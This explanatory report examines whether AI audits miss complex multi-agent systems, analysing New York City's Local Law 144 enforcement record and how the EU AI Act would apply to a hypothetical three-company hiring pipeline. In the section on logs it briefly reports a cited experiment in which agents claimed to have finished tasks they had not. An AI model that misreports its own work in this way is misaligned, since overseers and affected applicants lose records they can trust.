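# Whether AI audits and conformity assessments miss complex agent systems

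## What the question is and how audits work

In an AI audit, someone other than the system's builders checks it against a legal or technical standard. Some governments now require audits for certain uses, and some require makers to show that a system meets the law before they sell it. A common worry is that these rules will cover simple, well-documented products but miss complicated systems made of many models.

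Two hypothetical hiring systems both unfairly turn away older applicants. In the first, a vendor's tool scores each CV, and a recruiter uses the scores to decide whom to call. In the second, one company's software searches for candidates, another's screens and interviews them by chat, and a third's ranks whoever is left and gives the recruiter five names. An examiner can test the scoring tool by feeding it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. With the second system, the examiner first has to work out where the older applicants were lost, and the records are split among three companies. The search may never have found them, or the interviewing software may have written worse notes about them that the ranking software then relied on.

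The three-company system is invented but realistic. In *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025) presented Google's shared message format for agents from different vendors, using hiring as their example: a manager's agent asks other agents to find candidates and then helps schedule interviews, and another agent handles background checks. Workday, which sells personnel software, already offers hiring agents built on technology from two firms it bought, HiredScore and Paradox. Because Workday owns both, its product is easier to examine than a system split among separate companies. For *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) asked companies what they run and found that deliberately connected agents were still rare in mid-2026. So the worry is mostly about systems that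 are still to come.

### The terms

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as browsers, databases or email. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the system plans, acts, observes what happened, and repeats. A program that sends one question to a model and prints the answer has no such loop, so it isn't an agent. An agent pipeline is several models or agents, often from different companies, that pass work to one another to produce one result.

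The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's existing definitions cover them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that an agent is legally a system, not a model (the trained network inside the system). This matters because most of the Act's rules apply to systems.

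A legible system is one whose boundaries, maker, purpose and behaviour an outside examiner can establish from documents and tests. An examiner can establish the first three for the CV scorer, but its behaviour is harder. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives hiring as an example of a decision whose reasons are often impossible to find out. Still, the scorer makes one decision at one point, and an examiner can test that point. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes ordinary automated systems, which make a bounded decision that a record can capture, from agent systems, which spread the decision over several agents, each with its own context. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) similarly argues that a classifier that scores an application for a human decider needs only a conventional audit of the model, but an agent that reads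 invoices and acts on them without anyone's approval needs more.

In an audit, someone other than a system's producer checks it against a rule. A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale, and the maker often carries it out. The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems, whose uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, bring the Act's strictest duties for systems. The Act calls the party that puts a system on the market the provider and the party that uses it the deployer (European Commission, *Article 3*). According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the provider classifies its own system and usually assesses it too, and the Act requires an outside assessor only in limited circumstances. For most systems, a public authority therefore conducts an audit only after the sale, if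 at all.

### Six stages between a violation and a sanction

A violation leads to a sanction only if six things happen. The law has to cover the system. The authority has to know that the system exists, and has to select it. The examination has to go deep enough, the examiners have to find the fault, and a sanction has to follow. For a given violation, the chance of all six is:

P(sanction) = P(covered) × P(known | covered) × P(selected | known) × P(deep enough | selected) × P(fault found | deep enough) × P(sanction | fault found)

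The upright bar means "given", and each term counts only the violations that passed every earlier stage, so the product is exact and doesn't assume that the stages are independent. The order of the stages is a convenience. A whistleblower might report the fault before the authority has heard of the system, but all six conditions will still be true by the time the authority issues a fine.

The numbers below are invented. The EU's duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so they have no enforcement record to measure.

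| Stage | CV scorer | Three-company pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| The law covers the system | 95% | 80% |
| The authority knows it exists | 90% | 70% |
| The authority selects it | 20% | 15% |
| The examination goes deep enough | 90% | 65% |
| The examiners find the fault | 85% | 60% |
| A sanction follows | 80% | 65% |
| **All six** | **10.5%** | **2.1%** |

No single chance is as much as a third lower for the pipeline. The total is four fifths lower.

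There are reasons to expect losses like these at every stage, though some also apply to simple systems. Whether the strictest EU duties cover a system depends heavily on what its provider intends it for, which is often unclear. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. This shows that the categories are vague, but the study covers AI in general and doesn't measure how much agents worsen the problem. There is a more specific gap for the outside firms that make the tools agents rely on. Under the Act, these firms are neither model providers nor system providers, so they have to be governed mostly through contracts.

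Authorities learn of violations from the information that providers must file, from complaints and other outside alerts, and from their own investigations. Complaints are a poor way to detect violations in a pipeline of agents. Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that a user sees one interface and doesn't know that the agent behind it has passed the question to others. An applicant whom the search agent never found doesn't see any part of the system.

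Which systems regulators select for audit depends on how many staff they have. The EU's AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, had 125 people in late 2025, and a German draft law proposed 100 for Germany's national authority. These staff have many other duties, and a pipeline that spans three companies will presumably take more of their time than a single product.

Once an examination begins, problems can be missed partly because of the methods used. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) concludes that audit tools and skills have not kept up with the complexity of AI models, which is already a problem for single models. For agents, *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no audit of separate components can reconstruct harms that build up over many steps and several companies. Reid and colleagues agree that such failures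 can't be separated into the failures of individual agents, so they want governance to target the whole system. In the hiring example, each of the three agents could get a clean report and the result could still be unfair.

Even if the examiners establish that the result is unfair, they may struggle to say which agent caused it. Nugteren cites research in which this was hard even for experts with full logs. It may also be unclear whom to sanction, because control and knowledge are spread across several parties and none of them sees the whole. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem." Each of the three hiring companies could plausibly blame the other two.

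### The worry and the reply to it

The worry combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that complexity lowers several of the six chances at once. Officials have been saying something similar for a while. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the US telecommunications and information agency NTIA, noted that regulators increasingly face complex systems whose behavior is hard to understand and predict.

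The other claim is that makers may choose complexity because it lowers the chance of a fine. With the invented numbers and a fine of €1 million, a violation costs the maker of the CV scorer about €105,000 on average and the makers of the pipeline about €21,000 between them. If the added cost of building and running the more complicated design is less than the difference, a company that expects to break the rule has a reason to prefer it. This claim is harder to support, because companies also have ordinary reasons to connect agents, mainly to get more work done, and a regulator can't infer the motive from the design. The European Commission has considered the possibility. Its draft guidelines of May 2026, as Nugteren describes them, treat linked modules that together influence a high-risk decision as one system, so a provider could not escape the rules by splitting up a hiring tool. The guidelines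 do less about harm from interactions between separately controlled agents when no single arrangement of them serves a high-risk purpose.

Complex systems may, however, be easier to catch than simple ones. They tend to belong to large companies, which customers, journalists and regulators already watch, so the authority is more likely to know about them and select them. If the authority in the table selected 75% of pipelines instead of 15%, the pipeline's total would rise to 10.6%, matching the CV scorer's, even if every other chance stayed as low as before.

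A company can also store every message its agents pass to one another, whereas there is usually no transcript when a human recruiter rejects a CV. Reid and colleagues treat logging as a foundation for other controls. The customer-facing systems they came across were also fairly simple. Often only one agent was active at a time, and it passed the whole original request to the next. An examiner could probably follow a system like that quite well.

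The strength of the records argument depends on who holds the records. It looks strong for a product like Workday's, where one company can log everything. It is much weaker for three separate companies, because each provider analyses the interactions its own system encounters and, as Nugteren notes, the Act has no mechanism for pooling the findings.

### Complexity, size and secrecy

Part of the disagreement comes from treating complexity, size and secrecy as one thing. Complexity is how many parts, links and separate owners stand between the input and the result. Size is how big the company is, or how many people the system affects. Secrecy is how much information the owner withholds.

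Large effects, complexity and secrecy often go together, but they don't have to. A bank's credit-scoring model can have large effects and be closely guarded, yet have a simple structure. A two-person firm can assemble a complex pipeline from rented agents because, as Reid and colleagues observe, the technological barrier to deploying agents is low. Laws that use size as a stand-in for danger can miss such a firm. Gardhouse and colleagues raise this concern about recent California and New York laws, which apply to large developers and so may not cover highly capable agents from smaller companies.

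Confusing company size with system complexity can reverse a result. Suppose an authority audits 40% of the simple systems and 30% of the complex ones at large companies, and 10% and 5% at small companies. Complex systems are less likely to be audited in both groups. But if large companies own 80% of the complex systems and only 20% of the simple ones, the overall audit rate (the share of a population that the authority audits) is 25% for complex systems and 16% for simple ones. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that complexity makes an audit more likely, when in this example company size does. A fair test compares systems at companies of similar size.

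An authority can overcome secrecy with a legal power to demand documents, and the EU's authorities have that power, including access to source code under certain conditions. This power helps less with complexity, because a provider can't document behaviour that arises only when its agent interacts with someone else's. Some obstacles to auditing don't come from complexity. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) listed the complexity of the technology, the scope of the audited entities and the shortage of auditors as separate difficulties, and a shortage of auditors slows audits of simple systems too.

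### Why tax is the comparison

Tax authorities have long faced a similar problem. Taxpayers report their own facts, much as AI providers classify and assess their own systems, and there are far too few examiners to check them all. Taxpayers range from a person with one wage to layered groups of businesses that own one another, so researchers can compare how simple and complex cases fare under the same authority. Researchers have decades of data on how often authorities audit each kind of return (they rarely audit American partnerships, for instance) and how much extra tax the audits bring in. Some authorities also audit a random sample of returns, which helps them estimate how common violations are among taxpayers the usual methods would never select.

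One main limit of the comparison with tax audits is that an AI authority can't rank its cases in the same way. A tax office can weigh the money it expects to recover against the hours an audit will take, so a large sum can justify a long and difficult case. An unfair job rejection has no agreed monetary value. An AI authority therefore has no ready number for ranking its cases, and it may lack the incentive that large sums give tax auditors to examine complex companies.

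The other limit is that businesses have long had to file tax returns, so a tax office starts with a list of cases it might examine. AI authorities are only beginning to build such lists. The EU will have a database of high-risk systems, but providers make the first judgement about whether their systems are high-risk. We can therefore learn most from tax data about how cases are selected, how deeply they are examined and how well audits find faults, and rather little about whether the law covers a system or whether the authority knows it exists. An unregistered hiring pipeline, for example, would not lower the audit rate, because nobody would have counted it among the systems to audit.

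## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since 2023, so it has a record of enforcement, which the EU still lacks. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

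### What an employer has to do

The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer has to post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website before using the tool, and keep it there for six months after the last use. The employer also has to give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A notice in the jobs section is enough. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

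The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500 (one violation at $500 and 364 at $1,500). Failures to notify candidates count separately.

The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. If the tool selects people, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward, and then its impact ratio:

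impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply, and 80 men and 45 women move on to an interview. The men's selection rate is 80/200, or 40%, and the women's is 45/150, or 30%. The women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, meaning women advance at three quarters the men's rate. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer could post the 0.75 ratio and keep using the tool without violating this law.

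If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss large differences among the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the recruiter calls only the ten people with the highest scores, and nine of them are men, women get calls at a ninth of the men's rate.

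Auditors have to compare sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal much larger gaps, as in one of the City of New York's own worked examples, where an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Women have an impact ratio of 0.82 compared with men, but Asian women have a ratio of only 0.33 compared with the highest-scoring groups. The example includes just 12 Asian women, so a few people can change that ratio a lot. Age isn't among the required categories, so both of the hypothetical hiring systems in the introduction could get perfect ratios in this audit even though they turned away older applicants.

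The rules leave much of the rest to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors have to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They can also exclude certain periods from the data if they disclose the choice.

### Which tools count

The law covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation, if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's 2023 rule, that phrase applies only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion from another source, including a person.

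The difficulty is that outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, and the employer may not really know either. An employer that thinks the score counts for no more than work experience can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to report that conclusion to the city. (Providers make a similar first judgement under the EU AI Act.)

Having a person make the final decision doesn't take a pipeline outside the law. In the rule's own example, a tool that screens CVs early on needs an audit even though the employer doesn't use it to choose whom to hire. The law is less likely to apply if a person works alongside the tool at the same step. If a recruiter reads each CV next to its score and gives the two equal weight, the law doesn't cover the tool. A recruiter who nearly always follows the score is arguably giving it the most weight, but an investigator would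 need the hiring records to prove that.

Using several tools at once creates another gap. Suppose an employer averages equally weighted scores from three tools. No score outweighs the others, so if the employer considers each tool separately, the law covers none of them, even though software makes the whole decision. With weights of 40%, 30% and 30%, the law covers only the first tool. The department could reply that the three tools and the averaging formula form one "computational process", and that the employer relies on its output alone. That seems the better reading, but an employer deciding for itself whether the law applies has little reason to adopt it.

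Tools that work one after another are easier to bring under the law because each one rejects people by itself, but auditing them separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose each of three tools passes 50% of the men and 45% of the women who reach it. Each tool has an impact ratio of 0.9, which looks acceptable. But only 9.1% of women get through all three, compared with 12.5% of men, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.73. The rule allows an auditor to calculate the last tool's ratio from everyone who originally applied, which would reveal the combined effect. But an auditor using the last vendor's data may see only the candidates who reached that tool. Vendors can also pool data from many employers, which could hide a problem caused by one employer's combination of tools.

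The search agent in the three-company pipeline escapes the audit more completely. The rule defines a "candidate" as someone who has applied for a specific position. People the agent never found haven't applied, so auditors don't have to count them.

Other states use broader wording. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will cover tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Several tools could meet that test for the same decision, although the law requires notices but no bias audits. Illinois focuses on the result. Since January 2026, it has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on covered employment decisions.

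### What the first researchers found

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The study could not determine how many of the 373 employers without a posted audit, 95% of those studied, were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might use one but have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the definition doesn't cover it, or might be in breach. Its website would look the same in all three cases, so the number of violators could have been anything from zero to 373. The researchers called this situation "null compliance".

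Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fair, but the researchers noted that employers' discretion over whether the law applies to them could also explain these ratios. A company with an embarrassing result has a reason to reconsider whether the law applies to it.

### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025, and published the results in December 2025. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026).

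Part of the reason was that the complaint system barely worked. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, were misrouted and never reached the department. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. But lost calls probably don't explain most of why there were so few complaints. If only a quarter of real complaints got through, the two received would imply about eight attempted, which is still very few for a city with so many employers.

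A more basic problem is that candidates rarely know there is anything to complain about. On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people to report employers that used a tool without meeting the requirements. But candidates mainly find out that an employer used a tool from the notice the employer is supposed to give them, so an employer that illegally withholds the notice also removes the best source of complaints against it.

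The department reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that offers help with these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, but their main figures match DLA Piper's.

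Examiners can find many faults like these by reading what a company has posted, so the gap between one and 17 is striking. In the previous section's invented figures, examiners had an 85% chance of finding the fault in a simple CV scorer. If all 17 potential violations were real and included the department's one finding, the department found about 6% of them. The Comptroller attributed the gap to staff not following the department's own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office. However, some of the 17 may not be violations, and the department declined to investigate them fully.

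The department took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, which had identified them as having posted bias audits. So the review covered employers that had already accepted that the law applied to them. It could reveal a bad audit but not an employer that had skipped the audit altogether. The auditors suggested looking for those employers through leads such as federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, which the department didn't routinely follow up.

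The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since an agency that receives two complaints and reviews only companies with posted audits wouldn't see much evidence either way. The second is more persuasive, because about five months before the audit came out, the commissioner had told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described the department's approach as "education-first".

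The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix how it handles complaints, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints. These were arguably the most important recommendations, because handling complaints better does little if almost nobody knows to complain.

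### What changed in 2026

The department has since become much more aggressive, though mostly in other areas. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency. In May 2026, he listed for the council many actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees and other companies, but none concerning automated hiring tools (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). The department then had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, the most in its history.

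The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can also act without complaints when it knows which businesses to look for. In February 2026 it inspected employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 registered businesses, according to its *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026). Local Law 144 created no comparable register of employers that use hiring tools.

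That may soon matter more. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities under Levine and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The department also has a new research and analytics division, which should help with the kind of review it did badly before.

The law itself has changed less. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not change the duties in Local Law 144. A bill introduced in May would create a city office for AI with a complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. The portal would help people whose calls are now misrouted, but not people who never learn that software screened them.

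### Why simple systems escaped too

New York's record gives little support to the worry that complex systems will slip past auditors while simple ones get caught. Nobody has sorted the 32 companies' tools by complexity, so it is unknown whether the complex ones fared better or worse. But the known failures had little to do with complexity. Complaints went to the wrong office, and reviewers missed problems in published audits. If its owner posted nothing, a simple CV scorer was probably about as likely to escape the department's enforcement as any pipeline.

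This also weakens the idea that companies will make their systems complicated to avoid fines. An employer that put its chance of a penalty at 1% would expect to lose only about $5,500 a year, even if the penalty were the yearly maximum of $546,500. Adding agents could save it no more than that, and the agents cost money. Complexity becomes a useful way to evade the law only once the authority is reasonably good at catching simple violations.

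The worry is justified in one respect, because the department reviewed the companies with the most public documentation. Companies that posted nothing therefore avoided the criticism that came with posting an audit. But even an employer with a single scoring tool, rather than a complex system, can avoid review by deciding that the score never outweighs the recruiter's opinion.

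## The EU AI Act applied to a hiring pipeline of several agents

Whether the EU AI Act applies depends mainly on what a system is for, whereas New York's law depends on how much weight an employer gives to a score. An employer therefore can't avoid the Act just by having a recruiter make the final decision. Nobody has yet had to meet the Act's duties for hiring systems, so applying them to the CV scorer and the three-company pipeline from the introduction is partly prediction.

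### One system or several

The Act regulates AI systems one at a time, so someone has to decide how many systems a pipeline contains. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Luca Nannini and colleagues, April 2026) considers an agent that hands work to three specialist agents, and concludes that it could be one system or four, depending on whether the specialists are separate products or internal parts. In the hiring pipeline, three companies sell their agents separately, so there are at least three systems, including the CV scorer, and the whole pipeline may be a fourth.

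The number of systems matters because each needs its own conformity assessment, and separate assessments can miss their combined effect, as with the three tools in the New York example. Each company could truthfully record an acceptable impact ratio, but none would record the lower ratio for the whole process.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) partly address this problem by classifying linked modules as a single system. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that this includes agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. But the draft covers only classification, so it doesn't settle who has to test the combination.

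### Who the provider is

If the ranking company buys the search and interview agents and sells the whole pipeline under its own name, it is the pipeline's provider and must assess it as a whole. The Act requires it to have written agreements with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. This arrangement is the closest to that of the CV scorer, whose vendor is the only provider.

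An employer could instead buy the three agents and connect them itself. Each company is then the provider of its own agent, but it isn't clear who is the provider of the combination. Under the European Commission's draft, a buyer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that links three hiring agents under their original names hasn't renamed them or changed their purpose, so it takes on those duties only if linking them counts as a substantial modification. That depends partly on whether the vendors planned for such links, as a vendor that advertises its agent as compatible with other companies' agents presumably has.

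A regulator could reply that the employer has built a new system and put it into service for its own use, which would make it a provider under the Act's ordinary definition. That may well be right, but in May 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on how companies along the supply chain share responsibility. Without those guidelines, an employer has a decent argument that it is only a deployer. If that argument succeeds, nobody has to assess the pipeline as a whole.

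The problem gets worse if the agents find each other. With a shared message format such as Google's, a ranking agent might pick an interviewing agent from an online registry when it needs one. Discussing the tools that agents use, Nannini and colleagues point out that companies can't already have signed an agreement about a connection neither of them knew would happen.

Suppose the search company sells a general-purpose research agent, and an employer tells it to look for job candidates. Under the European Commission's draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly usable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them.

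If the search company clearly excludes hiring in all its materials, an employer that uses the agent for hiring anyway changes its purpose and becomes the provider. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2026 amendment under which the original provider must then give the new one documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The employer could then have all of a provider's duties but little of the information needed to perform them. A small firm might not know that it had become a provider, and the authority might not know either, because the firm wouldn't have registered anything.

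### Whether the pipeline is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. In hiring, these cover systems intended for recruitment or selection, in particular for placing targeted job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The CV scorer clearly belongs on the list, as does the interview agent, which evaluates candidates. The ranking agent clearly does too, since the European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated matching and ranking tools as an example.

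The search agent is a little less certain to be covered by the Act, but finding people for a job is recruitment in the ordinary sense of the word. Unlike New York's wording, the Act's also isn't limited to people who have applied.

Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling includes using personal data to predict how well someone will do a job. The European Commission also denies the exemption to a job-matching system whose recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

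An agent that only books interviews might fall outside the strict rules. In its *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the draft as leaving purely logistical tools outside those rules. But Nannini and colleagues think an agent is high-risk if it uses applicants' attributes to route interview bookings. Freshfields, another law firm, describes a limited exception to the single-system rule for genuinely separable components that do procedural or preparatory work.

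Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences a hiring decision, even if a person makes the final choice.

So a hiring pipeline is unlikely to avoid being covered at this stage. The Commission's draft isn't binding, but if the courts follow it, the pipeline's chance of being covered should be much closer to the CV scorer's than it was in the introduction's invented figures.

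Other uses are harder to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study that found nearly 40% of cases unclear, but the figure may be out of date. The AppliedAI Initiative published the study in March 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the final Act and three years before the Commission's draft guidelines. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as Gardhouse and colleagues' example of an agent that trains a company's own staff. The Act's list covers vocational training institutions, and it is unclear whether an ordinary employer that trains its workers is one.

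### Assessment and registration before the sale

The Act has two assessment procedures. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its own system and documents, then signs a declaration that the system complies. Under Annex VII, an outside body reviews both the system and the documents. Nannini and colleagues explain that among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need the outside body. The CV scorer and the hiring agents therefore go through internal control.

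No outside examiner checks a hiring pipeline before it is sold in the EU, so complexity can't help it pass such a check. New York is stricter in this respect because it requires independent auditors, but they check far less than an EU provider has to check about its own system.

Complexity does make it harder for an honest provider to assess its own product. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The vendor of a CV scorer can check this by comparing its scores with experts' existing judgments of the same applications. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, many agent tasks have no agreed correct answer. The planned technical standard on accuracy describes ways to measure it but doesn't specify how much is enough.

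An agent can also reach its answer by many routes. If it can use any of *k* tools at each of *n* steps, there are up to *kⁿ* sequences, so ten tools and six steps give a million. Nannini and colleagues rightly conclude that nobody can test them all before deployment, but a provider can check for unfair results without doing so. It could send matched applications through the whole pipeline and compare who reaches the shortlist. If 25% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones were shortlisted, a standard statistical test on about 1,100 applications from each group would detect the difference roughly four times in five. Software could easily process that many, but all three companies would have to cooperate.

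The provider must also register its system in an EU database before selling it. A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption has to register too. The Commission proposed dropping that requirement, but Parliament and the Council rejected the proposal in their March 2026 negotiating positions.

The database should give European authorities a list of products to check, which New York's department never had. An authority can learn roughly what it needs to know about the CV scorer from one entry. But it might find all three of the pipeline's agents in the database without learning that an employer had connected them, because private employers generally don't have to register the systems they use.

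### Logs, human oversight and monitoring

Once a system is in use, the provider must be able to trace what it did. For the CV scorer, a useful log records the application, the score and the model version. For an agent, the log also has to show why the agent chose one tool over another, why it abandoned a plan, and which earlier information affected a later step.

Nannini and colleagues judged in April 2026 that none of the common software kits for building agents produced good enough records. Their paper is legal research and reports no tests of the kits, so their judgment could be too harsh or out of date. They have a stronger point about what the log should contain. In an experiment they cite, agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. A log made up of an agent's own reports could therefore show that the agent invited an applicant to interview when no email went out, so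 the logging software has to check the outbox.

The Act also requires that people can understand a high-risk system, override its output and stop it. A recruiter who uses the CV scorer can open a low-scoring CV and disagree with the score. The recruiter at the end of the pipeline receives five names and can reject any of them, but can't reinstate someone the interview agent turned away unless the pipeline shows them the rejections.

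Checking afterwards is sometimes too late, because a rejection email can't be unsent. Nannini and colleagues say the provider must build in a human check before the agent takes an irreversible action that would leave an unacceptable risk. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act requires the provider to design oversight measures but doesn't clearly oblige the employer to implement them. The employer must follow the instructions and assign competent staff, but it is uncertain whether that extends to something as demanding as approving every rejection.

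After the sale, the provider has to monitor how its system performs and report serious incidents that it can link to the system. The CV scorer's vendor can study its own scores. The interview company might notice that older applicants get worse notes, but it wouldn't know whether the notes led to their rejection. The ranking company can't see which candidates the search agent missed. Each company could honestly find no link between its agent and an unfair shortlist, and then none of them would report anything.

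Applicants will be in a better position than in New York. Employers will have to tell them when they use a high-risk system and explain its part in any decision that significantly affects them. Anyone can complain to the national authority, but none of these measures will help someone the search agent never found.

Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. This duty applies to the provider of the pipeline's interview agent, because the agent talks to applicants. For now, the pipeline is therefore more heavily regulated than the simpler CV scorer, which the duty doesn't cover because it doesn't interact with people.

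### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A conformity assessment describes a system as it was on a particular day. Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new assessment. If someone other than the provider made the change, that party becomes the provider.

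This works well for the CV scorer because the vendor trains a new version, compares it with the old one, decides whether it needs a new assessment, and releases it on a known date. Agents can change in ways that are much harder to tie to a specific version or date.

| Change after the assessment | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The search agent picks a different tool from a list its provider documented and tested | No |
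| The ranking company retrains its agent in a way it specified in the original assessment | No |
| The interview agent retrains itself on past interviews, which its provider didn't plan for | Yes, if this affects compliance |
| The search agent starts using a database of people that wasn't on its original list | Unclear |
| The interview agent's stored memories gradually change which answers it rates highly | Unclear |
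| The employer replaces the ranking company with a competitor | Unclear, since the other two agents haven't changed |

Most of these answers follow from distinctions that Nannini and colleagues draw. The answer about the replaced partner extends their reasoning, and that case may be the most common in practice because businesses often change suppliers.

When an agent changes gradually, there may be no single event to assess. Suppose the impact ratio for older applicants is 0.95 when the interview company assesses its agent, and it then falls by 1% a month as the agent's memory fills up. After 18 months it is 0.79, just below the American warning level of 0.8, though no monthly change was large enough to stand out from ordinary variation. Nannini and colleagues trace the problem to the EU's general product rules, whose test for modified software suits patches and updates released on a particular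 date. They call this mismatch the deepest tension in the current framework.

The definition also gives providers a reason to foresee as much as possible. A company could write in its assessment that its agent "may use any suitable tool", then argue that it had planned for every tool the agent later picked up. That argument should fail because the provider also has to test what it foresees and assess the risks. But the provider does that assessment itself, and nobody will challenge a vague one unless an authority asks to see it.

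### Whether drifting agents can lawfully be sold

Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers can't lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if its behaviour drifts in ways they can't trace. A provider has to show that its system still behaves within the limits the provider assessed, which is impossible without a way to tell when the system goes outside them. The system therefore fails the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness, logging, human oversight and monitoring, which it must meet to go on the market.

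This reading of the Act is persuasive, but it covers only drift that the provider can't trace. A hiring company could remove much of the drift by fixing the list of tools, freezing the model and clearing the agent's memory between applicants. For the rest, Nannini and colleagues suggest keeping regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing it when the difference passes a set limit. They also cite a study that measured several kinds of drift in groups of agents, so tracing it may be feasible.

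They later soften this conclusion, writing that a provider need not have solved these problems before the sale as long as it has addressed them to the degree the Act requires. Authorities and courts will decide how much tracing is enough. They describe the ban as the current legal position, but the high-risk duties weren't in force when they wrote and still aren't.

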